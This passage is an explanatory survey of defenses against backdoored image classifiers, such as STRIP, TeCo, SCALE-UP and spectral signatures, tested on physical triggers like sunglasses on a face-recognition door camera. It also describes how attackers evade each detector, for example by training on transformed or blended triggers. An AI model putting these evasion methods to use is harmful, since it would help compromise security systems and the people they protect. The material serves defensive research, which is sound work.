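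K-Arm keeps the same objective but divides its time differently. A full scan of N classes takes N searches for backdoors that affect every class and N(N − 1) for those that affect only one, or 100 searches in total for ten classes. Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse couldn't finish scanning a TrojAI model with 23 classes in 15 hours. K-Arm first runs two short rounds of every search. It then continues one search at a time, favoring those whose masks are small and shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so a search that starts slowly may still be continued.

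K-Arm also checks for look-alike classes. If a small pattern turns cats into dogs, it looks for one that turns dogs into cats. When both are easy to find, the two classes are probably just similar, whereas a backdoor usually works in only one direction. This check might help with faces if the clean masks are small because the faces are naturally similar. But K-Arm still looks for one mask and one pattern, and Shen and colleagues exclude large triggers and filters from its scope. They tested it with digital triggers on about 4,000 TrojAI models and a few models trained on ImageNet.

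FeatureRE, introduced in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), moves the mask and pattern from the image to the network's internal activations. If a is the list of activations at a chosen layer, FeatureRE looks for a mask m and a pattern t such that every triggered image satisfies

m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The equation requires the activations selected by the mask to take fixed values, at least approximately, and leaves the rest free. At the same time, the program learns a function that turns clean images into triggered ones. It flags a class if the reconstructed trigger succeeds on more than 80% of images, without comparing that class with the others.

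In principle, this suits a worn object better, because two photographs of the same tattoo have different pixels but might still produce similar values in a few neurons. The available evidence doesn't show how FeatureRE would perform on photographs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) tested FeatureRE, Neural Cleanse and UNICORN against backdoors written directly into a model's weights, and on average the three did little better than guessing, but the triggers were digital.

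UNICORN searches for the kind of alteration as well as the trigger itself. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, write a triggered image as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

The function φ converts the image into another representation, where a mask and a pattern describe the trigger more simply, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse. UNICORN uses two neural networks to approximate φ and its inverse, and optimizes them together with the mask m and the pattern t. UNICORN flags a class if the reconstructed trigger succeeds more than 90% of the time.

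In the UNICORN paper, Wang and colleagues compared the methods on small classifiers, 20 backdoored with each type of trigger and 20 clean. The table shows how many of these each method flagged.

| Method | Pasted patch | Photo filter | Warping | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 18 | 1 |

UNICORN's gains on filters and warping are large and came without more false positives, though it took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. All eight attacks in the paper were digital, and some of its settings look unsuitable for worn objects. By default, the mask can cover only about 10% of the converted image, and the triggered picture must remain visually similar to the original. A bandana changes the picture far more than these settings allow. UNICORN also assumes that the activations that carry the trigger are separate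 from those that describe the rest of the image. Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on a model with a pasted patch, but the correlations in the face models leave some doubt that it would hold for them.

BEAGLE instead starts from examples of an attack. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the defender had ten triggered images and 100 clean ones for each known backdoored model. The program splits each triggered image into an estimate of the clean picture and an estimate of the trigger. It then summarizes features such as the trigger's size, position and color, and uses them to guide the search in other models. For the TrojAI polygons, the new search penalized masks outside a range of about 1,030 to 1,600 pixels, which matched the examples, rather than simply looking for the smallest mask.

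Adding these rules to Neural Cleanse reduced the clean TrojAI models it flagged from 85 to 21 out of 552, but also reduced the backdoored models it caught from 85 to 76 out of 92. BEAGLE's own scanner was 95% accurate on warped images, compared with 65% for the original Neural Cleanse.

Those results also come only from digital triggers. A company that had caught someone using sunglasses to fool its door camera might be able to supply the ten pictures. BEAGLE would then have to estimate what the face looked like behind the lenses and find a rule that covered changes in pose, lighting and reflections, which Cheng and colleagues didn't test.

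## STRIP: blending a suspect image with clean ones

Neural Cleanse has to reconstruct a trigger before it can detect a backdoor. In *STRIP* (2019), Gao, Xu and colleagues present a filter that skips this step and checks each image at run time. The owner of the door camera would need only the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean photographs.

The method relies on a working trigger still controlling the model's prediction when an overlay makes the face hard to recognize. If the filter overlays another person's picture on Bob's photograph, the model's prediction should become uncertain. But if Bob is wearing the trigger, the model should keep predicting "Alice" whatever the overlay. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, the model's label for a clean 8 varied with the overlay. When the 8 had a white square in the corner, the model always labeled it 7, the attacker's target.

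### From blends to a verdict

For each incoming image, the program does the following:

1. It picks N clean images at random from the defender's collection.
2. It blends each one with a copy of the incoming image, by taking a weighted sum of the two at every pixel.
3. It runs the model on all N blends and records the probability of each class.
4. It computes the entropy of each prediction and averages the N results.
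5. It flags the incoming image if the average is at or below a threshold.

Entropy measures how unsure a prediction is. For blend n, with yᵢ as the probability of class i, it is

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ · log₂ yᵢ

and the image's score is the average

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when a prediction puts all its probability on one class and log₂ M when it spreads that probability evenly over M classes.

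The defender sets a separate threshold for each model and doesn't need to see a trigger to do it. They compute H for a set of clean images, take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores, and assume that the scores follow a normal distribution. The threshold is μ − 1.64σ for a false positive rate of 5% and μ − 2.33σ for 1%.

Gao and colleagues mostly used 100 blends per image. Ten were enough for traffic signs, and the check took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for classification.

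### An example with ten people

Suppose the door model knows ten people and the sunglasses survive every blend. Each time, the model gives Alice a probability of 99% and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other nine. The entropy of each prediction is

−0.99 · log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 · log₂ (0.01/9) ≈ 0.014 + 0.098 ≈ 0.11 bits

and so is the average. A model with no idea who is in the picture would give everyone 10%, for an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

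Now suppose the sunglasses still activate the backdoor in only three of every ten blends, and the model guesses uniformly on the other seven. The average entropy rises to 0.3 · 0.11 + 0.7 · 3.32, or about 2.36 bits, which is much closer to the 3.32 bits of a uniform guess than to the 0.11 bits of a working trigger.

Real models' predictions are rarely that uncertain. On CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, clean images had a mean score of 0.97 bits with a standard deviation of 0.30 in one of Gao and colleagues' tests. That puts the threshold for a 5% false positive rate at about 0.48. If the seven failed blends each score the clean mean of 0.97, the average is 0.71, which is still above the threshold, so STRIP accepts the image. With these figures, the trigger has to work on nearly six blends in ten before STRIP flags it, or eight in ten at a false positive rate of 1%. A backdoor that works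 on almost every ordinary photograph can therefore escape detection if it works on only half the blends.

The formula also doesn't measure whether the predictions agree. If the model gave "Bob" a 99% probability for one blend and "Carol" 99% for the next, the average entropy would still be 0.11 bits, and STRIP would flag the image. Clean images pass because blending usually makes each prediction uncertain, not simply because the predictions vary. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) instead describes the score as the entropy of the averaged prediction, which would rise when the predictions disagree.

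### Results on pasted triggers

Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of dataset and digital trigger, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP detected 98.15% of the digits with a white square and every triggered image in the other four tests. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests, the lowest score of any clean image was 0.029 bits, while no triggered image scored above 0.00000001 bits.

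Making the trigger large or faint didn't help the attacker either. One trigger was a Hello Kitty picture spread over the whole image at 70% transparency, and a suitable threshold separated all the triggered images from the clean ones. When a small trigger was 90% transparent, so that a person could hardly see it, STRIP still caught 99.9% of the triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

STRIP did worse in later tests by other researchers. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used a picture of a phoenix as the trigger and allowed a false positive rate of 10%. STRIP caught 82% of triggered images on one backdoored model and 89% on another. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024) tested STRIP on vision transformers, a newer type of network than the ones Gao and colleagues used. On average, STRIP missed almost half the images from three standard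 digital attacks: a pasted patch, a blended pattern and a warp.

### Results on face photographs

The table shows the average share of triggered photographs that STRIP caught in Wenger and colleagues' face models, and how much that share varied across the ten possible target people. The false positive rate was 5%.

| Trigger | Triggered photographs caught | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 41% | 24 points |
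| White tape | 39% | 17 points |
| Bandana | 39% | 18 points |
| Dot stickers | 34% | 14 points |
| Tattoo, filled in | 21% | 12 points |
| Tattoo, outline | 11% | 7 points |

A filter that flagged 5% of all pictures at random would catch 5% of the triggered ones. STRIP caught about twice that share for the outlined tattoo and eight times that share for the sunglasses, so blending does provide some signal. But an attacker wearing sunglasses would still evade it more than half the time.

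STRIP's success depends heavily on whom the attacker impersonates, especially when the trigger is the sunglasses. Part of this variation could come from the threshold. Wenger and colleagues had only about 107 clean photographs outside the training set, and if they used those to set the threshold, a few unusual faces could have shifted it noticeably.

The objects also rank differently than they did for Neural Cleanse, which missed every bandana model and did best on the dots. This makes sense because STRIP tests each photograph separately, so all the blends of a picture contain the same object at the same angle and in the same light. Changes in pose and lighting between photographs, a plausible reason for Neural Cleanse's failures, therefore can't directly hurt STRIP. They could still matter indirectly if a model trained on many views of an object responds less strongly to each one.

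### Do real objects fade in the blend?

Wenger and colleagues attribute the low rates to visibility. In their view, STRIP works on digital triggers with distinctive patterns and very bright pixels because these remain visible after blending, while real objects fade. When the trigger fades, the model gives the blends a range of labels, as it would for a clean photograph.

They inferred this and report no measurement of it. The paper gives neither the attack success rate on blended photographs nor the entropies behind the detection rates. A range of labels alone also wouldn't fool the formula in Gao and colleagues' paper, because the model must be unsure of the individual answers too. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) gives a similar explanation for why its trigger resists STRIP better than pixel patterns do.

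This explanation could be tested by strengthening the overlay in small steps and recording how often the model still gives the target label. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. With ordinary, highly successful triggers, the predictions stayed stable and the entropy stayed low as the disturbance grew. When the attacker had deliberately weakened the trigger during training, the predictions soon became inconsistent, and the entropies overlapped with those of clean images. So STRIP depends on how well a trigger withstands disturbance, but the experiment doesn't establish that sunglasses or tattoos withstand it badly.

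The face experiment offers some indirect support. The bandana and the sunglasses, which kept working best under blur, compression and noise, are among the three objects STRIP caught most often. STRIP caught the outlined tattoo least often, and that tattoo has the least ink to show through another picture. But blur and noise don't lay a second face over the first, so they are an imperfect substitute for blending.

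In Gao and colleagues' transparency test, by contrast, STRIP almost always caught a trigger at 10% of its full strength, even though such a trigger is fainter than a pair of sunglasses in most blends. The attacker had trained that model on equally faint examples, so it had learned to respond to a faint trace of the trigger. Detection therefore depends less on how visible the trigger is to a person than on how the model responds to what remains of it after blending. But the lack of faint training examples doesn't fully explain the misses on faces, because STRIP also caught opaque pasted triggers that the model had only learned at full strength.

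Brightness alone isn't a good explanation. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) describes the blend as adding the two images directly and reports that STRIP missed some low-intensity digital triggers. In a direct sum, white pixels stay white because they are already at the maximum, but black lenses add nothing, so the other photograph shows through. Sunglasses should therefore be among the hardest objects to catch, yet they have the highest detection rate in the table.

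The trigger's location may also matter. According to *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), STRIP works when the trigger sits in a corner and fails when it overlaps the main content, because the overlay then changes the trigger's texture. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, the corners are black in every image, so the overlay leaves a white square there intact. All six accessories were on the face, where the second person's eyes or mouth could cover them. However, STRIP caught the Hello Kitty trigger, which overlapped everything in the picture, so overlap alone doesn't defeat the method.

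### Digital triggers that also escape

STRIP misses several kinds of digital trigger. Gao and colleagues themselves identified one that works only on images from certain source classes. In the door example, sunglasses would make the model classify the contractor as Alice but would have no effect on his colleagues. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, the trigger made the model classify images from seven classes as "horse" 98% of the time, but ships only 20% of the time and trucks 12%. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed somewhat, but a defender would need examples of triggered images to use the difference. Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP is not effective against such triggers.

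*Demon in the Variant* (2019) explains that the model's response depends on both the trigger and features of the source class. The overlay mixes in features of another class, so the trigger may stop working even if it remains perfectly visible. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) found a similar weakness in malware classifiers, where STRIP's AUROC was 0.80 for a universal trigger and below 0.49 for a selective one.

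*FaceHack* (2020) reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP caught none of the faces altered with image filters. The paper with the phoenix trigger reports that detection "degrades heavily" for filters, blended patterns and physical triggers. The attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* gives every image its own pixel pattern, and its triggered images had much higher entropies than those of the attacks it was compared with.

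An attacker can also train a model to evade STRIP. Gao and colleagues blended triggered images with clean ones, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training data. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time on unblended images, but clean and triggered images now had similar entropies. A defender could still notice the tampering, because the entropies of clean images rose above 3 bits and no longer followed a normal distribution.

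Some physical attacks combine several of these difficulties. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) left the labels correct and hid faint changes in photographs of the target person without the accessory. The resulting backdoor worked only when one particular other person wore the accessory. In their test, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without a defense. STRIP caught 0.0% of the triggered photographs and flagged 6.7% of the clean ones, which is worse than flagging at random. They attribute this to the model's reliance on natural facial features together with the accessory, since blending destroys both. They add that STRIP's assumption of a consistent trigger may not hold for a backdoor limited to one source person. Their result therefore can't show how much of the failure comes from using a real object.

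*FIGhost* (2025) used fluorescent ink on traffic signs as the trigger. Across four models, STRIP lowered the attack success rate by only 2.88 percentage points on average. The paper suggests that the overlay may cover the ink, which varies in transparency, but does not measure this effect.

The face models of Wenger and colleagues give a better idea of what a real object changes. Their poisoned photographs showed all ten volunteers wearing the trigger, so the backdoor was meant to work for anyone, as STRIP requires. Their white tape is also physically similar to the white square. STRIP caught 39% of the faces with tape, compared with 98% of the digits with a square, even though the digit test allowed fewer false positives. But one test used photographs of faces and the other used tiny black-and-white digits. Running STRIP on face models trained with a pasted white square would show how much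 of the gap is due to the tape being real.

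## Flipping, shrinking and corrupting the image to disable or expose a trigger

STRIP disturbs an incoming image to check for a trigger. A defender could also disturb the image to stop the trigger from working, without trying to detect it. Li and colleagues proposed this in the paper that showed how sharply a backdoor can weaken when its trigger moves by two or three pixels. The defender doesn't know where the trigger is, but can move everything in the image at once.

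Two tested defenses, Flip and ShrinkPad, try to disable a trigger by changing the image. Flip mirrors the image from left to right. ShrinkPad shrinks it by a few pixels and places it at a random position inside a black frame of the original size. Neither method needs clean images or access to the model's parameters.

### Results on fixed triggers

The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Each cell gives results for two network designs, VGG-19 and ResNet-34.

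| Trigger | No defense | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque square | 100% / 100% | 1.1% / 0.8% | 22.7% / 14.9% | 1.6% / 1.5% |
| Faint square | 100% / 100% | 0.9% / 0.8% | 40.8% / 18.2% | 1.8% / 1.8% |
| Symmetric pattern | 95.6% / 98.7% | 95.7% / 98.8% | 67.1% / 24.2% | 3.7% / 4.8% |

Flipping moves a square from one corner to the other side of the picture, but it leaves a symmetric pattern in place. Shrinking by two pixels allows nine positions for the smaller picture, one of which puts the square back in its corner. This may partly explain why the squares still work fairly often. Shrinking by four pixels allows 25 positions.

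Flip lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point, and four-pixel ShrinkPad lowered it by 2.5 to 4.3 points. Flipping would lower accuracy more where left and right matter, as on road signs that show which way to turn.

Li and colleagues also changed the trigger's brightness. The trigger used in training was a square with a gray value of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Darkening the square sharply reduced the attack's success rate, but brightening it had little effect.

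### Training on a trigger that moves

The defense works because the model has only ever seen the trigger in one place. Li and colleagues showed that an attacker can remove this weakness by transforming the poisoned images at random during training. The attacker then minimizes

Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + E[ Σ ℓ(θ, T(x′ⱼ), yₜ) ]

T is a random transformation, and E is the average over all possible transformations. Computing that average would take too long, so the program draws one transformation each time it uses a poisoned image. In the experiment, T was a random flip followed by ShrinkPad with up to four pixels.

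After this training, the opaque square succeeded 100% of the time under every defense in the table, on both networks. The faint square succeeded at least 98.7% of the time, and the symmetric pattern 86% to 99%. These figures are a best case for the attacker, because the defender applied the same kinds of transformation the attacker had used in training. According to *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the same study, the researchers also transformed the clean training images. Otherwise the model might have learned ShrinkPad's black border as a second trigger.

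Photographing a real object produces much of this variation without extra work, because the object looks different in every poisoned photograph. A model trained on these photographs is unlikely to depend on the trigger's exact position, which ShrinkPad disturbs.

Li and colleagues tested this by photographing printed CIFAR-10 pictures from near and far. The pictures already contained the square when printed, and no worn object was tested. The model trained on transformed triggers gave the target label, "deer", for every picture shown, while the ordinary backdoored model gave it for none. The longer version of the paper reports the same outcome for photographs of pictures unlike those in CIFAR-10. Neither version gives the number of photographs or a success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work on photographs of prints, but not how often.

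### A printed trigger held up to a webcam

In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) measured the effect of many more changes. They used a published face recognition model that could recognize 2,622 people and had a backdoor triggered by one fixed square pattern. They altered the square before inserting it into face pictures, then recorded how often the model still gave the target label. With the unaltered square, the model gave that label for 89% of the people it could recognize and for nearly all people outside that set.

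Moving the square usually lowered the attack's success rate, although moving it toward the center of the picture could raise the rate. Rotation and shearing also weakened the attack. Shrinking the square weakened it much more than enlarging the square did. Covering the inner part or the upper left of the square weakened the attack far more than covering the same number of pixels elsewhere on it.

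Sharpening the image had almost no effect on the attack, and stronger contrast or opacity made it more successful. Compressing the finished picture as a JPEG lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. Among changes too slight for a person to notice, Pasquini and Böhme found none that reduced the rate below 50%.

The attack succeeded more often when the square didn't touch the face. But the backdoored model also assigned 32% of those faces to the target when there was no trigger. Most were small faces, which even the original model recognized only 54% of the time, so the higher success rate partly reflects ordinary errors.

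For the live test, the researchers printed the square, mounted it on a rigid backing and gave it to eight volunteers. Each volunteer held it next to their face and moved it until it matched a frame on the screen, and the program then took a picture. The program also inserted the digital square at the same position in a clean picture of the volunteer. The printed and digital versions succeeded at similar rates under the same rotation, resizing or shift. The model was usually less confident about the printed one, by an amount that varied between volunteers.

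This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose fixed square failed in the photographs. The on-screen frame is a likely reason for the difference. It removed most of the misplacement that a camera would normally introduce, so the test isolated the effects of printing, lighting and the lens, which were small. An attacker at a door would have no such frame and would have to practice getting the position and distance right.

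### Changes that would stop a worn object

The webcam results come from a model that had learned only one version of its trigger. For a backdoor trained on varied photographs, a more useful predictor of whether a defense will work is whether the defender's change falls outside the range of those photographs. Shrinking a face by a few pixels makes the person look slightly farther from the camera, and the poisoned photographs probably already include that variation. Blur, compression and noise also had little effect on the bandana and sunglasses triggers in tests by Wenger and colleagues.

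Flipping may be an exception, because cameras don't normally produce mirror images. If every poisoned photograph shows a tattoo on the left cheek, the model may not respond to one on the right. Flipping the image would then stop the attack, unless whoever trains the model adds flipped copies to the training data, as Wenger and colleagues did. Flipping would do little against sunglasses, which are nearly symmetric. Hiding most of the trigger object should also stop the attack, but a defender who doesn't know what the object is would have to hide much of the face too.

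An attacker can create the necessary variation without taking photographs. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used image-editing models to add an object, such as a red flower, to pictures of dogs. The flower's shape, size and position varied between pictures. They then printed triggered test images and photographed the prints. The flower's success rate was 96% on the original files and 98% on the photographs, while the rate for a fixed black-and-white grid fell from almost 100% to 0%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 42 photographs, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to chance.

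Real flowers worked less reliably. On 100 photographs, the success rate was 65% when 5% of the training images were poisoned and 89% when 30% were. Variation in the edited pictures evidently covered only some of the differences between real scenes.

*DETOUR* (2026) applies the same principle to object detectors. During training, it scales, shifts and rotates the trigger so that the backdoor also responds to it from other viewpoints.

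### TeCo: uneven resistance to corruption

If a transformation can't disable the trigger, the model's response to the transformed image may still reveal the attack. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced TeCo, which needs only the model's output labels and corrupts each incoming image in 15 ways, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity.

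For each kind of damage, the program raises the severity until the label changes and records that level. If the label never changes, it records a 6. The image's score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded levels, and TeCo flags the image if the score is above a threshold.

In an invented example with only five kinds of damage, suppose the label of a clean face changes at levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2. The standard deviation is 0.63. For a triggered face, the levels might be 1, 6, 6, 1 and 6, because two kinds of damage destroy the trigger immediately and the others never do. The standard deviation is 2.45. With a threshold of 1, which Liu and colleagues suggest for defenders who have no clean data, TeCo flags only the triggered face.

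TeCo therefore relies on the trigger resisting some kinds of damage much better than others. If an object kept working as a trigger under all 15 kinds at every severity, all the levels would be 6 and the score would be 0, lower than for most clean faces.

This could be a problem with worn objects that resist blur, compression and noise, as the bandana and the sunglasses did. If a trigger instead weakens along with clean accuracy, triggered and clean faces might produce similar levels. But these are only three of the 15 kinds of damage, and a real object may be sensitive to one of the others.

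Liu and colleagues tested seven attacks, all digital, on five image datasets. The average AUROC was 0.943, but it depended on the network as well as the trigger. For a pasted patch on CIFAR-10, it was 0.911 with one network design and 0.682 with another. Their threshold of 1 gave an average accuracy of about 79%.

### SCALE-UP: brighter copies of the image

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, built a detector on the earlier finding that brightening a trigger hardly weakens it. Since the defender can't brighten only the trigger, the program multiplies every pixel value in the image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Values above the maximum are cut off there. The score is

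SPC = (number of brightened copies that keep the original label) / 5

If four of the five copies of a face still get the label "Alice", the score is 0.8. SCALE-UP flags images whose score exceeds a threshold. A second version uses a few clean images to adjust the score for each class, because brightening changes the predicted label less often for some classes than for others.

The method relies on the trigger still determining the label after most of the picture has been washed out. Guo and colleagues prove that it does in a simplified model of training when the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks usually poison far fewer images, so the evidence for ordinary backdoors has to come from experiments.

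The cutoff also creates a weakness, as Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) explain in *IBD-PSC*. Brightening can turn so much of the picture white that a white square disappears into it. Brightening also doesn't change completely black or white pixels, so a clean image made mostly of them may keep its label and look suspicious.

The effect on worn objects should depend on their color. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, skin at 0.4 turns white at the first multiplication, while a black lens at 0.02 reaches only 0.22 at the last. The sunglasses would therefore stay visible on a blank white face, but white tape would vanish. Only a test could show whether the model would still predict "Alice" without the surrounding face.

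### Benchmarks that call a digital trigger physical

Both detectors have published scores against PhysicalBA, an attack by Li and colleagues. Despite the name, its trigger is a pasted patch rather than an object in a scene. The attacker transforms the patch at random during training, and the benchmarks insert it into standard test images.

*BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022), another attack in these comparisons, uses a particular rotation or shift of the whole image as the trigger instead of an object. Hou and colleagues class it as a physical attack too.

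The table shows the AUROC values that Hou and colleagues measured. The first number in each cell is for CIFAR-10 and the second is for 200 ImageNet classes.

| Method | Fixed patch | Patch transformed in training (PhysicalBA) | Rotated or shifted image (BATT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.931 / 0.840 | 0.884 / 0.618 | 0.449 / 0.554 |
| TeCo | 0.998 / 0.978 | 0.748 / 0.926 | 0.914 / 0.690 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.962 / 0.967 | 0.969 / 0.932 | 0.959 / 0.967 |
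| IBD-PSC | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.972 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 0.998 |

On CIFAR-10, TeCo did much worse on the transformed patch than on the fixed one, but on the larger ImageNet pictures it did only slightly worse. SCALE-UP's scores changed little. Guo and colleagues also ran ShrinkPad as a detector on CIFAR-10, and its AUROC fell from 0.951 for the fixed patch to 0.631 for PhysicalBA. This supports the earlier result that defenses that move the trigger fail when the model was trained on a moving trigger.

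Despite its high AUROC, SCALE-UP with its default settings flagged 91% of clean CIFAR-10 images from the target class in the PhysicalBA test. At that rate, it would turn the real Alice away from the door about nine times in ten. It also flagged 24% of the other clean images.

Hou and colleagues propose IBD-PSC as a replacement. It multiplies certain parameters in the model's later layers by 1.5 instead of changing the image. Unlike pixel values, which can't go above white, these parameters have no fixed upper limit. IBD-PSC makes five altered models, averages their confidence in the original label, and flags the image if the average is above 0.9. In the same test, its false positive rates were 4% for the target class and 1.5% for other images. However, it needs full access to the model, and these results are for pasted patches, not objects in front of a camera.

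### The attacker's trade-off

An attacker who uses a real object as a trigger needs a backdoor that tolerates changes in distance, angle and light, and that tolerance also protects the backdoor from ShrinkPad. Input transformations mostly stop backdoors that depend on exact pixels, which often fail anyway when a camera captures the trigger.

A trigger that tolerates disturbance can also be easier to detect, because STRIP and SCALE-UP both look for predicted labels that stay the same when the image is disturbed. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues trained a backdoor to stop working when the image was brightened, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467, slightly below chance. But a small amount of random noise greatly reduced the new backdoor's success rate, and camera noise might do the same.

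Liu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they trained attacks to evade TeCo. For a pasted patch, one setting lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.911 to 0.675 but also lowered the attack success rate from 95% to 30%. For an invisible trigger with a different pixel pattern for each image, the AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591 and the attack still succeeded 92% of the time. But the ordinary version of that trigger had a 0% success rate when Wang and colleagues printed and photographed their dog pictures.

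The trade-off may be less strict for worn objects, because ordinary photographs don't look like ones whose pixel values have been multiplied by 11. In principle, a model could learn to ignore sunglasses in the multiplied images and still respond to them in sun, shade and profile. The attacker would need to control the training procedure, so a contractor who can only supply photographs could not do this. Guo and colleagues' failed attempt suggests that doing both is hard, but they used a fixed patch on tiny images, so their model never had to handle changes in viewpoint.

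## Spectral signatures and activation clustering: looking for poisoned training images

The defenses described so far examine a finished model or the images it receives. A company that trains its own model also has the training photographs, including the poisoned ones, which spectral signatures and activation clustering try to find. Both methods train a model on the suspect data, then compare the activations of all images with the same label.

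In the door camera example, the model recognizes the real photographs of Alice by her features and the poisoned ones by the sunglasses. The two kinds should therefore produce different activations, even though they have the same label.

### Spectral signatures: scoring images along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take the activations from one of the network's later layers as an image's representation, written R(x). For each class, the program does the following:

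1. It averages the representations of all images with that label and subtracts the average R̄ from each one.
2. It finds the direction v along which the centered representations vary most.
3. It scores each image by its squared position along that direction:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

4. It removes the images with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the defender's upper estimate of how many are poisoned.

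The defender then trains a new model on the remaining images. The program removes some images from every class, including classes that contain no poison.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They used digital triggers (a single pixel, an X or an L) and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the target class. In nine of the 16 main experiments, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2% after retraining, because 57 images were too few to teach the model the backdoor.

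The search has to use activations, because when the researchers ran it on raw pixels, the trigger was too weak a signal to find. Training amplifies that signal in the activations, since the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. The researchers also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to see whether more variety among clean images would hide the poison. When "pets" was the target class, the method still removed every poisoned image.

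Some digital attacks do evade it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test where the target class contained 100 poisoned images and the defense flagged 135 images. For most pairs of source and target classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned. Flagging 135 images at random, or 15% of the class, would have caught about 15 poisoned ones, so the poisoned images must have looked more typical of the class than many clean ones.

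### When the method can separate the two groups

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the scores are certain to work. Let ε be the share of images with the target label that are poisoned. This poison share differs from the poisoning rate, which counts all training images. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average representations of the clean and the poisoned images, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

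‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, with 0 < ε < 1/2

If the condition holds, there is a cutoff along v with less than a fraction ε of the clean images beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images within it. The condition requires the two averages to be at least 7.7σ apart at a poison share of 10%, and 11σ apart at 5%. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work when the groups are closer together.

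A version for finite datasets requires the share of poisoned images to be below one quarter. It also requires more images as the number of activations per image grows.

Using a photographed object as the trigger could affect both sides of the inequality. According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), the method relies on the trigger adding a shared, consistent feature to all poisoned images. If sunglasses produce different activations in sun and shade, the poisoned group spreads out and σ² rises. If the network represents them much like any other facial feature, the clean and poisoned averages move closer together. Pixel variation doesn't guarantee either effect, because a network can produce similar activations for quite different pictures of one object.

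The limit of one half on ε matters because the scores measure distance from the average of the whole class, which lies closer to the larger group. If the clean and poisoned averages are a distance d apart, the clean average lies εd from the class average and the poisoned average lies (1 − ε)d from it.

Suppose a class has nine clean images at position 1 along v and one poisoned image at −9. The class average is 0, so each clean image scores 1 and the poisoned one scores 81. If the class instead has three clean images at 10 and ten poisoned ones at −3, the average is still 0, but each clean image scores 100 and each poisoned one scores 9. The method then removes the clean images first, even though the two groups don't overlap.

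### Activation clustering: splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) records the activations of the last hidden layer for every training image. For each class, it reduces these to ten numbers per image using independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. It then divides the class's images into two clusters using k-means, which starts with two center points, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its images, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.

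K-means always returns two clusters, with or without poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is suspicious. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tend to split roughly in half, while poison forms a smaller cluster. The defender flags a cluster if it holds less than the largest share of the class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned.
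- **Silhouette score.** For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over the class. A high value means that the class really consists of two groups, and the defender then flags the smaller one.
- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the images left out. Let l be the number that get their original label and p the number that get the most common other label. If l/p is below 1, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned.

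The method worked almost perfectly on pasted triggers. With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, it correctly labeled 99.97% of images as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It also found every poisoned image in a set of traffic signs, where the trigger was a picture of a sticky note pasted onto images of stop signs.

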